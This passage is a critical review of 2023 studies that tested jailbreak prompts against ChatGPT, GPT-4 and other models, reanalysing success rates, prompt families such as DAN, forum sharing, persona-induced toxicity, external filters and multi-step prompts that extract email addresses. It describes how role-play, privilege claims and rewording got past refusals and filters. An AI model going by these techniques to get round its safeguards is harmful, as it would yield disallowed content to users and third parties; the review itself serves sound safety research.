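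The two large patterns can't be compared with each other either. They contain 70 and 62 prompts, but only 76 prompts used pretending, so at least 56 belong to both. Their rates are close because most of their prompts are the same.

Logical reasoning and program execution are at the bottom of the ranking mostly because of one weak prompt that they share. For each pattern and question, Liu and colleagues list the average number of successes in five repeats, followed by a measure of spread. When a pattern has two prompts, as these do, the two numbers are enough to work out each prompt's result. For example, 2.5 ± 2.5 means that one prompt succeeded five times and the other never. Across all 30 questions in the six scenarios, the entries for both patterns yield the same series of low scores because, according to the 2024 paper, one prompt combined both patterns with text continuation. That prompt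 succeeded in 37 of 150 attempts, while the other logical-reasoning prompt succeeded in all 150 and the other program-execution prompt in 139.

The researchers attributed the poor result for program execution to ChatGPT sometimes analysing the program without answering the question inside it. This may be true of the weak prompt, but it can't be a general drawback of programs, since the other program prompt succeeded in 93 percent of attempts, slightly more often than the top pattern did in the same scenarios.

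Liu and colleagues also used the spread to measure robustness, meaning how consistently a prompt works when repeated, and judged logical reasoning to be the least consistent pattern. But the spread reflects differences between the prompts within a pattern. The translation pattern had zero spread on every question because it had only one prompt, even though that prompt succeeded 1, 3, 1, 4 and 0 times out of five on the questions about unlicensed professional advice. Logical reasoning had a large spread because one of its two prompts always worked and the other seldom did.

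### Harmful content and the other scenarios

GPT-4 improved most clearly on harmful content, which covers hate, harassment, violence and the exploitation of children. Jailbreak prompts in this category succeeded in 1,432 of 1,950 attempts on GPT-3.5 (73.4 percent) and 882 of 1,950 on GPT-4 (45.2 percent). The researchers suspected that OpenAI's safeguards depended on the meaning of a text and that GPT-4 understood meaning better. But better understanding should have helped with fraud too, and successful fraud attempts fell only from 1,711 to 1,491. Perhaps OpenAI had trained GPT-4 more heavily to refuse hateful and violent requests, but the test results can't show which explanation is right.

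Some of the GPT-3.5 counts also appear to be in the wrong rows. The table of patterns must describe GPT-3.5, because its 70 role-play prompts alone had 1,393 successes with harmful content, far more than GPT-4's total. For unlicensed professional advice, the same 70 prompts had 1,284 successes. The other eight prompts had only 200 attempts, so the total can't exceed 1,484, but it is listed as 1,546 in the comparison of the two models. The count for privacy is also impossible, by a smaller margin.

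Both columns in that comparison run from the highest number to the lowest, so the researchers may have sorted the GPT-3.5 numbers without moving the labels. If the order in the table of patterns is right, harmful content had 1,546 successes on GPT-3.5, and that number fell by 43 percent on GPT-4 instead of 38. The overall averages are the same either way because they use the same counts.

In the other five scenarios with refusals, GPT-4's rates were much closer together, from 65.9 percent for unlicensed professional advice to 76.5 percent for fraud. Each rate depends on five questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. GPT-4 had refused all 25 direct requests in the fraud scenario, but this did not indicate that it would resist jailbreak prompts.

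Liu and colleagues also compared the strength of the safeguards with penalties in American law, though they warned that they were not legal experts. They noted that harmful content was the hardest to obtain, although the law they cited for it, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, carried only civil penalties. Content for fraud was among the easiest to obtain, even though wire fraud carried up to 30 years in prison. But a maximum sentence is a crude measure of how dangerous a particular answer is, and section 230 is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post.

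### Four versions of one prompt

The researchers compared four versions of DAN, a role-play prompt that users kept revising, to see how prompts changed over time. They tried each version 200 times, including 50 attempts in the two scenarios without refusals.

| Version | Date given | Successes of 200 | Successes of 150 in the other six scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 |
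| 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 |

The figures in the last column are calculated by assuming that all 50 attempts in the other two scenarios succeeded, as they did throughout the study. Liu and colleagues attributed the rise to users writing new versions after OpenAI noticed the older ones and began to block them.

This is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Version 5.0 may have done badly because OpenAI had trained the model against it, or because it was always a weaker prompt that later writers improved. Telling these apart would require testing version 5.0 on the model as it was when the prompt first appeared. The dates don't help, because three of the versions share one, perhaps the day somebody uploaded them. Nearly all the rise also happened between 5.0 and 7.0, and the three later versions differ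 by only four successes.

### Prompts that had already worked

The test included only prompts that somebody had thought worth posting and the researchers had then judged suitable. People rarely post prompts that have failed. The 66.1 percent for GPT-4 therefore measures only how often a prompt from a public collection of apparent successes worked on a new question. This is the relevant figure for someone willing to copy text from a website. According to Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat*, where Albert introduced the site, visitors could vote prompts up or down, so such a person could pick the most popular prompts and would probably do better than the average.

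This selection may also have favoured GPT-4. The collection began before GPT-4's release, and all four DAN versions, for example, predate it. Their writers had adjusted them by trial and error against GPT-3.5, so some of GPT-4's advantage may come from the prompts having been developed on a different model. A fair comparison would require prompts that people had developed for GPT-4 with the same effort.

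The prompts also came from only one source, Jailbreak Chat, while a larger 2023 collection included Reddit and Discord as well. Liu and colleagues found that other prompts on the internet resembled theirs. That makes the sample more typical, but it also means that the 78 prompts contain far fewer than 78 separate ideas. With 40 questions and many near-copies among the prompts, the 31,200 attempts provide much less evidence than 31,200 independent ones would.

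The researchers wrote the questions themselves, which gave them control over the topics, but the labels don't always fit. Their printed example for adult content is about distributing intimate images without consent, which is mainly a crime against the person shown. A model might treat it quite differently from a request for erotic fiction. Questions from real users, or from people outside the team, would have made the scenario rates easier to interpret.

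Judging by hand was sensible in early 2023, when no reliable automatic method existed. The three judges worked separately, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Their standard for success was also low. In the 2024 paper, the team explains that it checked only whether ChatGPT gave a coherent reply, not whether the content was accurate or feasible. A confident but useless answer about malware therefore counted as a full success. The team left grading answers by quality to later studies.

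### The same prompts on later snapshots

For the 2024 paper, Liu, Deng and colleagues ran the 78 prompts on newer versions of both models. This time they named the snapshots. The older ones date from 1 March 2023 (GPT-3.5) and 14 March (GPT-4), and the newer ones from 13 June. The results for the older snapshots probably come from the first study, because the counts for direct requests to GPT-4 are identical and the 2024 paper's total of 62,400 attempts is exactly twice the original number.

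On the June snapshots, the average success rate was 53.08 percent for GPT-3.5 and 30.20 percent for GPT-4. The researchers report that both models still answered every question about government decisions but had begun to refuse direct questions about campaigning. Without government decisions, the averages fall to about 46 and 20 percent, assuming they weight all eight scenarios equally. Direct requests in the original six scenarios now almost always failed. The percentages in the text imply that GPT-3.5 answered one of 150 and GPT-4 answered two.

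These figures call for some caution because some labels and totals in the paper contradict one another. One table also still shows both models answering every direct question about campaigning, apparently because it contains the results from the older snapshots.

The ranking of the patterns changed almost completely. The simulated jailbreak, previously first, dropped to last on GPT-4 with 19 percent. Program execution rose from last to third on GPT-3.5. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise open claims to higher privileges. The models may have learned this, but two prompts are weak evidence, and OpenAI could have produced the same result by training against those two texts.

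That possibility affects the whole comparison, because the prompts had been on a public website for weeks or months, where OpenAI could read them. A lower success rate for old prompts shows that those prompts had become less effective, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones. Kang and colleagues had already seen OpenAI's updates stop many of their exact prompts while modified versions kept working. Liu, Deng and colleagues tested their prompts unmodified, and these still succeeded in about three in ten attempts against the June version of GPT-4, counting the questions about government decisions that it never refused.

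## A year of observing the forums where prompts were shared

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how people shared prompts. Liu's team had taken its 78 prompts from one website and did not study who had written them, where they had first appeared or how long they circulated. Most of Shen and Chen's team worked at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They published a first version in August 2023, using prompts collected up to early May, and later extended the collection to December. The full collection contains 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, of which 1,405 (9.3 percent) are jailbreak prompts. The others are ordinary prompts shared in the same places, for example to make ChatGPT act as a translator or storyteller.

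### How the researchers found the prompts

The 14 sources were three forums on Reddit, six servers on the chat service Discord, three websites for sharing prompts and two public datasets. On Reddit and Discord, the researchers looked for posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks, extracted the prompts with a program and checked them by hand. They took every prompt from Jailbreak Chat, the site that Liu's team had used. The first version included 78 prompts from that site, the same number that Liu and colleagues had kept three days earlier, so Liu's whole sample probably makes up about 12 percent of that version's 666 jailbreak prompts.

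This method finds only prompts that people tagged and posted in the usual format, so it would have missed any that were pasted into a comment or posted without the tag. The largest of the three Reddit forums had 79,436 posts by the end of April 2023 but yielded only 108 prompts.

Tags can also be wrong. To check them, three people labelled 200 random prompts from the jailbreak set and 200 from the ordinary set. They agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement). Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that the dataset was reliable, but kappa measures only agreement among the labellers, who could have agreed perfectly that a tag was wrong. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, reused the collection, called its labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreak prompts by hand. The figure of 1,405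 is therefore best understood as the number of prompts that users presented as jailbreaks.

### Who posted them

The researchers traced the jailbreak prompts to 803 accounts. Of these, 78.7 percent (about 632) shared only one prompt, while 28 accounts (3.5 percent) kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

One person can have several accounts. Some of the 632 accounts may also belong to people who reposted a prompt they had found elsewhere, and the data can't distinguish them from people who wrote one prompt and lost interest.

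### Sorting the prompts by wording

Many of the 1,405 prompts were edited copies of one another. To find the families, the researchers compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. "Cat" and "cart", for instance, are one change apart. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked two prompts if the score was above 0.5. The number of pairs was

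1,405 × 1,404 / 2 = 986,310

and 0.457 percent of them, or about 4,500, passed the threshold. An algorithm called Louvain then divided this network into groups that had many links inside them and few between them. The usual measure of such a division is its modularity:

modularity = share of links inside groups − share expected if the links were random

The Louvain algorithm produced 131 groups with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms scored slightly lower and found between 127 and 140 groups, so the number doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. It probably depends more on the similarity threshold, because a stricter one would split groups whose prompts had become less similar over time.

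In the first version, the eight largest of 74 groups contained 196 of the 666 prompts. The largest group consisted of 43 close variants of the original DAN prompt. Prompts in another group claimed that the model had a special operating mode and gave a false reason why it had no information about that mode. Others set up a fictional world or asked for two replies, one from a character who opposed the normal answer. Nearly all relied on claims that the model couldn't check.

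These groups aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' three types, because Liu's team sorted prompts by the idea behind them, whereas the algorithm compared only the wording. If two people wrote up the same idea independently, their prompts would land in different groups, and a long prompt with one new trick in the middle would stay in its original group. The 131 groups therefore record copying well, but their number is a poor estimate of how many different ways there are to get past a safeguard.

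### From Reddit and Discord to prompt websites

The first prompt of the largest family appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Prompt families reached websites last, on average 19.6 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Someone who studied only the website Jailbreak Chat, as Liu's team did, would have seen most prompts about three weeks late.

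Three of the eight largest families circulated mainly on Discord, whose servers people join through an invitation link. Some users there asked others not to post the prompts in public, because they feared detection. In August 2023, Shen and colleagues concluded from this that sharing was moving from public to private places, and advised providers to watch the private ones.

The researchers reached a different conclusion from the data up to December. By then, sharing had shifted from Reddit and Discord to websites that collect prompts, which anyone can read, including OpenAI's staff. This trend is based on more data than the earlier one, which came from about four months of posts. But it too may partly result from the method, since a website lists all its prompts in one place, while the researchers saw only six Discord servers.

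The prompts in circulation changed gradually. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained only on the first month's prompts missed 0.2 percent of attacks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later.

### A test on six models

To find out how well the shared prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took 13 prohibited scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy and left out the sexual abuse of children. For each scenario they asked GPT-4 to write 30 questions that it could not answer under the policy, and then checked the questions for relevance. They put every question to each model five times with every jailbreak prompt in the test:

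13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 55 prompts = 107,250 attempts per model

The number 55 follows from the published total. The first version used 24 prompts: the earliest, the latest and the most typical from each of the eight largest families.

The six models were the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and three smaller open models called ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. Together they produced about 640,000 replies, too many to read, so the researchers had ChatGLM judge them. A reply counted as a success if it answered the question rather than refusing or describing the subject only in general terms.

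ChatGLM's verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 89.8 percent of 400 replies. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly counted as successes about 14 percent of the replies that did not answer the question. It can't have made this mistake often with plain refusals, because it recorded only one success among 150 direct requests about fraud to GPT-3.5. Most of these errors were probably in ambiguous replies, such as those in which the model plays the role but provides little information. Jailbreak prompts produce many such replies, so ChatGLM may have overstated their success rate more than that of direct requests. ChatGLM was also one of the six models under test, so it judged its own answers.

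GPT-3.5 answered 41.0 percent of direct requests. The rate rose to 68.5 percent with the average jailbreak prompt and to 99.8 percent with the best one. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the best would come closer to 99.8 percent than to the average. Five prompts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

People had been sharing the oldest of those five prompts online for more than 240 days, but it may not have worked on ChatGPT for all that time. The researchers measured its success on snapshots from March 2023, while OpenAI kept changing the public product.

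### Where jailbreak prompts made a difference

The 41.0 percent average for direct requests combines scenarios that GPT-3.5 nearly always refused with others that it seldom refused. The next table gives the results for each scenario from the first version. In that version, the average jailbreak prompt scored slightly higher on GPT-3.5 (70.8 percent) than in the later one.

| Scenario | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, jailbreak prompts | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, jailbreak prompts |
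|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 65.0% | 9.3% | 61.6% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 52.8% | 1.3% | 52.1% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 66.4% | 7.3% | 55.5% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.6% | 12.0% | 45.3% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.1% | 24.0% | 47.9% |
| Privacy | 13.3% | 62.2% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Government decisions | 34.7% | 74.2% | 41.3% | 67.9% |
| Economic harm | 54.7% | 78.4% | 72.7% | 85.5% |
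| Health advice | 60.0% | 68.3% | 47.3% | 69.3% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 84.0% | 79.3% | 86.4% |
| Legal advice | 78.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 86.8% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 90.8% | 97.3% | 93.6% |

Jailbreak prompts raised the average success rate on GPT-3.5 from about 9 to 61 percent in the first six scenarios, but only from about 69 to 79 percent in the other seven. An overall average hides this difference, as it did in Liu's study.

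The later version shows the same contrast. Success rose from 5.3 percent with direct requests to 51.7 percent with jailbreak prompts for illegal activity, but fell from 96.7 to 89.6 percent for political lobbying. GPT-3.5 almost never refused to help with lobbying, so a jailbreak prompt could hardly raise the success rate but could lower it. The prompt may have triggered a refusal that the direct question would not have, or led the model to stay in character without answering. In the first version, success for lobbying also fell with the open models, from 80.0 to 68.8 percent for Vicuna and from 100 to 87.5 percent for ChatGLM.

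GPT-4 had written the questions as ones it could not answer, but it answered 44.2 percent of them when the researchers asked directly. Its description of its own limits evidently did not predict its behaviour well. The result also suggests many of the questions were less objectionable than their labels implied. One printed example is the common question of how to structure a will to reduce inheritance tax.

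The choice of questions can greatly change a result. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered every direct question about government decisions, while Shen and colleagues found that it answered 34.7 percent. The example question Liu and colleagues printed was about lawful police work. The one from Shen and colleagues was about forging identity papers to get through immigration checks, which doesn't fit OpenAI's rule on official decisions well.

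The two studies also got different results for GPT-4. In Liu's test, it refused direct requests much more reliably than GPT-3.5 did. In the first six scenarios above, GPT-4 answered about 13 percent of direct requests and GPT-3.5 about 9 percent. This second comparison deserves more weight because it used 180 questions and Liu's used 30, although an imperfect program judged the answers. OpenAI probably made less progress on direct requests between the two models than it appeared to in Liu's test.

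Dolly had received no RLHF and answered 85.7 percent of direct requests. Jailbreak prompts raised this only to 89.0 percent. Vicuna had also received no RLHF, but its developers had trained it on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. It answered only 6.7 percent of direct requests about illegal activity, presumably because it had learned from ChatGPT's refusals in those conversations.

### What changed between March and November 2023

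Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later snapshots of GPT-3.5. The mean success rate of the jailbreak prompts was 68.5 percent on the March snapshot, 67.1 percent on the June snapshot and 10.3 percent on the November snapshot. Direct requests succeeded about 41 percent of the time on all three. By November, a direct request was about four times as likely to get an answer as one using a typical jailbreak prompt.

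The model could have improved by learning to detect the disallowed question inside a jailbreak prompt or by learning to respond to the text around it. To find out which, the researchers combined the blocked prompts with harmless questions. The model refused those too, so it must have been responding to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question. The steady rate for direct requests also supports this, since a general tightening of what the model would discuss should have lowered that rate as well.

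Shen's team ran the same prompts and questions on dated snapshots of the model, so the November results are much stronger evidence that OpenAI was blocking known prompts than Liu and colleagues' comparison of DAN versions. But they don't show how OpenAI did it. OpenAI could have trained the model on examples of the prompts or put a separate check in front of it, and outside researchers couldn't have distinguished between the two.

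Rewording the prompts made them partly effective again, raising the success rate of the best one from 47.7 to 85.7 percent. The model had therefore learned to recognise particular texts better than the ideas behind them.

As with Liu's prompts, OpenAI could have read many of these texts online. The researchers had also reported their findings to the company and published their data with the first version in August, so their disclosure may have contributed to the drop in November.

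Refusing harmless questions can also affect ordinary users. In the first version, the researchers found that many jailbreak prompts resemble the prompts people write for role-playing games, so a safeguard that reacts to wording can block some of those players along with the people it is meant to stop. The researchers used known jailbreak prompts in their test with harmless questions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary role-play prompts were also refused.

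The June result is harder to reconcile with the 2024 rerun by Liu's team, which found that the success rate of its 78 prompts on GPT-3.5 fell from 87.2 to 53.1 percent between the March and June snapshots. Shen's team saw almost no change. One possible reason is that all of Liu's prompts dated from before May, whereas Shen's collection ran until December and may have included prompts written after June and adjusted until they worked on the newer model. The studies also used different questions and judges, so the cause remains uncertain.

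### External filters

The researchers then checked how many of GPT-3.5's disallowed answers each of three external filters would have stopped. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the jailbreak prompts' mean success rate by 9.1 percentage points, a filter from the OpenChatKit project by 3.0 points and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails by 1.9. With OpenAI's service in place, the average jailbreak prompt would still have succeeded about 59 percent of the time.

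Much of this follows from what the filters were designed to detect. In the first version, OpenAI's service reduced the success of the most effective prompt by 26.7 points for pornography and 14.0 for hate speech, but by only 0.7 each for malware and fraud, because its categories didn't cover those two subjects. NeMo Guardrails had a different weakness, which was that it used a second language model to check whether a request broke the policy. In this test that model was the March snapshot of GPT-3.5, so a prompt that worked on the chatbot had a good chance of working on the guard as well.

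In the later version, filters unexpectedly did much better against the most effective prompts, and the best filter cut their success rate by 43.1 points. Tone may explain this. Some families told the model to swear or insult the user in every reply, and in the first version more than 20 percent of the replies from one such family were toxic, against 1 percent for the DAN family. OpenAI's filter lowered the DAN family's success rate by only 0.1 points, but lowered the rate of a family that produced many offensive replies by 12.2 points. If the most effective prompts in the later test also produced crude language, the filter may have caught the language and not the disallowed information, and a user could have avoided it with a politer prompt.

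After a reduction of 43.1 points, a prompt that had worked nearly every time would still succeed in more than half of all attempts. A filter of this kind was useful as a second layer, but in 2023 it could not make up for a model's failure to refuse.

### What forum data miss

Forums show only what people post, so they miss anyone who writes a prompt, gets an answer and tells nobody. Serious criminals have good reason to keep quiet. Prompts written for a single request are also likely to be missing, since they are of little use to anyone else. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreak prompts seen in the wild are reusable. That may be true of the prompts researchers have seen, but people also have the most reason to share reusable prompts.

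A count of posts also cannot show how often people used a prompt, since one may have had thousands of users and another none. Votes help a little, and Piet and colleagues used archived vote counts from Jailbreak Chat to estimate which prompts were popular on a given day in 2023. But the site listed the highest-rated prompts first, and that position probably brought them more users and more votes.

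The best data would be the conversations themselves, which only the providers have. Piet and colleagues considered testing on such conversations but ruled it out because of privacy restrictions. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what share of ChatGPT's users attempted a bypass in 2023, what they asked for, or what they did with the answers.

The forum data also leave out failed attempts, as Liu's collection did, so they can't show how hard it is for an ordinary person to write a prompt that works.

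### Watching 92 people try

In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues addressed that last gap by recording people as they wrote prompts. The researchers had first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 with 448 prompts from forums and websites, using 161 disallowed questions of their own. Two human annotators independently scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer, and a third decided when they disagreed.

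The researchers calculated two figures for each prompt. One was the share of replies that scored above 0, so that even an empty but willing reply counted as a success. The other used the highest score among the five replies to each question:

expected maximum harmfulness = sum of the highest scores / number of questions

The success rate for the five prompt categories ranged from 20 to 29 percent, and the expected maximum harmfulness from 0.70 to 0.95 on the scale of 0 to 3. The success rates are far below the 68.5 percent that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5, even though Yu and colleagues defined success more generously. One likely reason is that the 161 questions left out lobbying and professional advice, which the models seldom refused. The model versions may also have differed, but Yu and colleagues give no snapshot dates.

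The researchers also altered one highly effective prompt piece by piece to see which parts mattered. Changing the names of its characters made little difference. Many variants on the forums differed in little more than such names, so in practice they were probably the same prompt.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, through social media and word of mouth. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed those who answered 5 or below as novices and the rest as experts. Half of each class could use ChatGPT to help write prompts, and the other half had to write them without any language model, which made four groups of 23.

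Every participant had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The task was based on a case in China, where police had arrested a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to create fake news. Participants saw no examples of jailbreak prompts. They could make as many attempts as they liked, each in a new conversation, and stop whenever they wanted. Everyone received a $15 gift card at the end.

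Fifty participants, 39 of them novices, tried the direct request, and it failed every time. This gives the study a clear baseline, which many scenarios in the bulk tests lacked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes to the request, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, and these also failed.

After that, expertise made a difference. The experts' best attempts more often scored 2 or 3, and the experts tended to have more successes overall. Some novices got only refusals. The researchers chart these results without giving the counts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their abstract states that users often succeeded regardless of expertise, which is true only in the sense that many novices also succeeded.

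Most experts imitated prompts they already knew. The paper gives the number as 41, or 95.3 percent, but 41 of the 46 experts would be 89.1 percent. The novices' prompts were more varied, perhaps because they had fewer examples to copy. Some novices came up with a pattern missing from the 448 collected prompts, claiming that the answer would protect somebody from harm. Everyone who used this approach got at least one detailed story, though the researchers don't say how many people did.

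Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores. The published test statistic of −1.44 corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between the two halves of the sample, each with 46 people. A study of this size would detect a real gap that large only about three times in ten, so the result doesn't show whether such help matters. The printed p-value of 0.1159 doesn't match the statistic, which should give about 0.15, but neither value is significant.

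Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to other people and requests. Participants judged their own expertise, and few rated themselves 8 or higher. Nearly two thirds were between 18 and 25, and nobody was over 45. The task was also one of the easier ones, since misinformation had the highest success rate of the six scenarios for every category of prompt in the researchers' own test of collected prompts. Novices might have done much worse with a request for working malware, and people with a real motive might have persisted longer than volunteers with nothing to gain from another attempt.

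The recordings included failed prompts, which forums leave out. There were at least 766, an average of more than eight per participant. Yu and colleagues fed these to an automated system in which one language model kept rewriting a prompt and another rated the replies. Within 100 rounds, the system had turned 729 of them into prompts that produced a fake news story. The 37 that still failed were short, simple requests of one or two sentences from early in people's attempts.

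## Studies of a single kind of harmful output

The bulk tests covered many prohibited scenarios but mostly recorded only whether the chatbot answered. Other researchers in early 2023 each studied one kind of harm, using a measure suited to it. They checked how insulting a text was, whether an email address was correct, or whether a story repeated a known falsehood.

### Four subjects in one early study

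Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023) had already tried to cover several harms at once in *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*. They tested the version of 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. They chose four subjects (bias, robustness, reliability and toxicity) after reviewing 305,701 tweets about the chatbot. For each subject, they ran standard test sets and then added small tests of their own.

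On the standard sets ChatGPT mostly did as well as older models or better. When it continued fragments of harmless text, 0.5 percent of the results were toxic, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 percent for two other models. The team's own tests were less flattering:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 disallowed direct requests | ChatGPT answered 2 |
| The 98 refused requests, reworded | It answered 95 |
| 43 conversations in the role of a rude fictional character | 42 toxic replies |
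| 100 open questions that invite common misconceptions | 24 false answers |
| 100 programs to guess a person's occupation from age, race and gender | 87 biased, and 31 still biased after a request to remove the bias |

The same program scored both toxicity tests, so the gap between 0.5 percent and 42 of 43 comes from what the researchers asked for. In the second test, they told ChatGPT to be toxic while playing a character. A test set built from harmless text measures how the model behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it, so a good score is no evidence that its refusals will withstand an attempt to get around them.

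Some of the small tests favoured a harmful result. A program that guesses someone's occupation from race and gender can hardly avoid bias, so the 31 programs that stayed biased after a correction are better evidence than the first 87. The count of false answers also depends on strict reference answers. One ChatGPT answer counted as false because it said that the colour red "is believed to anger the bull", which repeats the misconception without quite endorsing it.

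Two of the researchers wrote the 100 disallowed requests, reworded them and judged the replies, and they never disagreed. The researchers describe the rewording as a change to creative writing in one passage and as an assigned role in another, so it is unclear which weakness accounts for the 95 successes. They also warn that ChatGPT may have gone through three versions in two months.

### Toxic speech under 90 personas

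In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) studied one of these subjects on a much larger scale. In March 2023 they assigned GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 personas, including politicians, dictators, journalists, athletes, ordinary names and bare descriptions such as "a bad person". They asked each persona to comment on 123 targets, among them countries, religions, races, professions and genders, and collected five replies for each pairing. They also had the personas complete 2,000 unfinished phrases. The study produced more than half a million replies.

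For the scoring they used Perspective API, a Google service that websites use to screen comments. It gives a text a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. The researchers kept only the highest score for each pairing:

toxicity = max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅)

They then averaged these maxima. This average describes the worst of five replies and overstates how toxic a typical reply was. If one reply in ten is highly toxic, about 41 percent of sets of five will contain at least one.

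They also measured how often the model answered an openly toxic request instead of refusing it, which is close to an attack success rate.

| Persona | Toxicity | Toxic requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% |

The widely quoted sixfold increase is the rise from 0.11 to 0.64. The score is an estimated probability, not a measure of severity, so the increase does not mean that the replies were six times as offensive. The last column is more useful for judging the safeguard. Adding a few words of description made a model that had refused 87 percent of toxic requests answer nearly all of them.

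Unless the researchers state otherwise, their toxicity figures come from requests to say something bad about the target. Average toxicity was 0.28 for these requests, 0.17 for neutral requests, and 0.13 for requests to say something good. More than 8 percent of the replies to neutral requests still scored above 0.5, but that figure apparently includes the dictators and the deliberately nasty personas.

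Among the real people, dictators had the highest average (0.40), followed by journalists (0.29) and athletes (0.24), with businesspeople at 0.15. Individuals within a group could differ widely, as with Richard Nixon's persona (0.35) and Nelson Mandela's (0.13). The gaps between male and female personas (0.26 and 0.22) and between Republicans and Democrats (0.27 and 0.25) were statistically significant but small.

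To find out why the personas differed in toxicity, the researchers asked an older OpenAI model how likely each one was to be "good" or "bad", since ChatGPT often declined to answer. This rating had a correlation of 0.7 with toxicity. The toxicity apparently reflected ChatGPT's own bias for or against the person, which may have little to do with how the person spoke.

Deshpande and colleagues point out that the results for the targets reverse the usual pattern of abuse online. Comments about Northern Europeans averaged 0.29 and comments about Africans 0.10, and men attracted more toxicity than women. The researchers suspected that the people who rated replies for RLHF had given more feedback on insults against some groups than others, but they didn't test this. The list of personas may also have contributed, since fifteen were dictators, who were especially hostile to countries associated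 with colonial powers. Part of the score may also come from the scoring program reacting to the mere mention of certain groups, as early versions of OpenAI's own filter did.

The researchers set the personas through the system parameter, an API field where developers write instructions for the whole conversation. The ChatGPT website had no such field in March 2023, so visitors could only type a role as an ordinary message. The website also had OpenAI's external filter. The results therefore apply most directly to apps that other companies built on OpenAI's model. There, the developer chooses the persona, and a user may receive insults without having tried to bypass safeguards.

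Zhuo and colleagues and Deshpande and colleagues both found that the chatbot's toxicity was low by default and high when it played a character, though the studies differed in how they accessed the chatbot and which personas they used. Deshpande and colleagues nevertheless present their findings as contrary to the earlier ones.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (November 2023) reported that an earlier method, which disguised requests as programming tasks, no longer worked. Newer jailbreak prompts from the internet made ChatGPT abusive even in reply to harmless questions. The researchers thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm because writing such prompts takes effort. This reasoning does not apply to an app whose developer has already set a hostile persona.

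### Email addresses and phone numbers

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked for contact details they already had. They could therefore mark an email address as right or wrong, without the element of opinion that is always present in a toxicity score.

One source was the Enron dataset, a public collection of about half a million emails from an American energy company. The researchers expected that OpenAI had trained on it, because several popular websites host copies. They listed 88 people with addresses at the company, 100 people with addresses elsewhere who appeared less often, and 300 phone numbers. They also collected 50 email addresses and 50 phone numbers from the web pages of computer science professors around the world.

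The researchers put the questions to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT through the API, first directly and then with a known jailbreak prompt. Their own multi-step prompt also exploited two other patterns in the model's answers. The model tended to stay consistent with an agreement that the tester had written into the conversation on its behalf, and it was more likely to give a private detail when asked to guess it than when asked to disclose it. They collected five answers for each person and took the most frequent.

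| Correct answers from ChatGPT | Direct | Jailbreak prompt | Multi-step prompt | Most frequent of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 Enron addresses | 0 | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| 100 less frequent addresses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 professors' addresses | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 Enron phone numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 professors' phone numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trained refusals clearly mattered here. The direct method, which earlier researchers had used on older models, now failed almost completely, though five tries found a correct email address for 7 of the 88 Enron employees. Five tries with the multi-step prompt found one for 70 of them. But an attacker who doesn't know the right address can't pick it out of five candidates, so the 52 found by majority vote are a fairer measure of what an attacker would gain.

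It is much less certain that ChatGPT memorised those 52 addresses. Most Enron addresses follow the pattern of first name, full stop, last name and company domain, so anyone who knows the pattern can work them out. Majority voting doesn't separate memorisation from inference, because a model that applies the pattern consistently also gives the same answer every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, although they write in their findings that ChatGPT memorises certain personal information.

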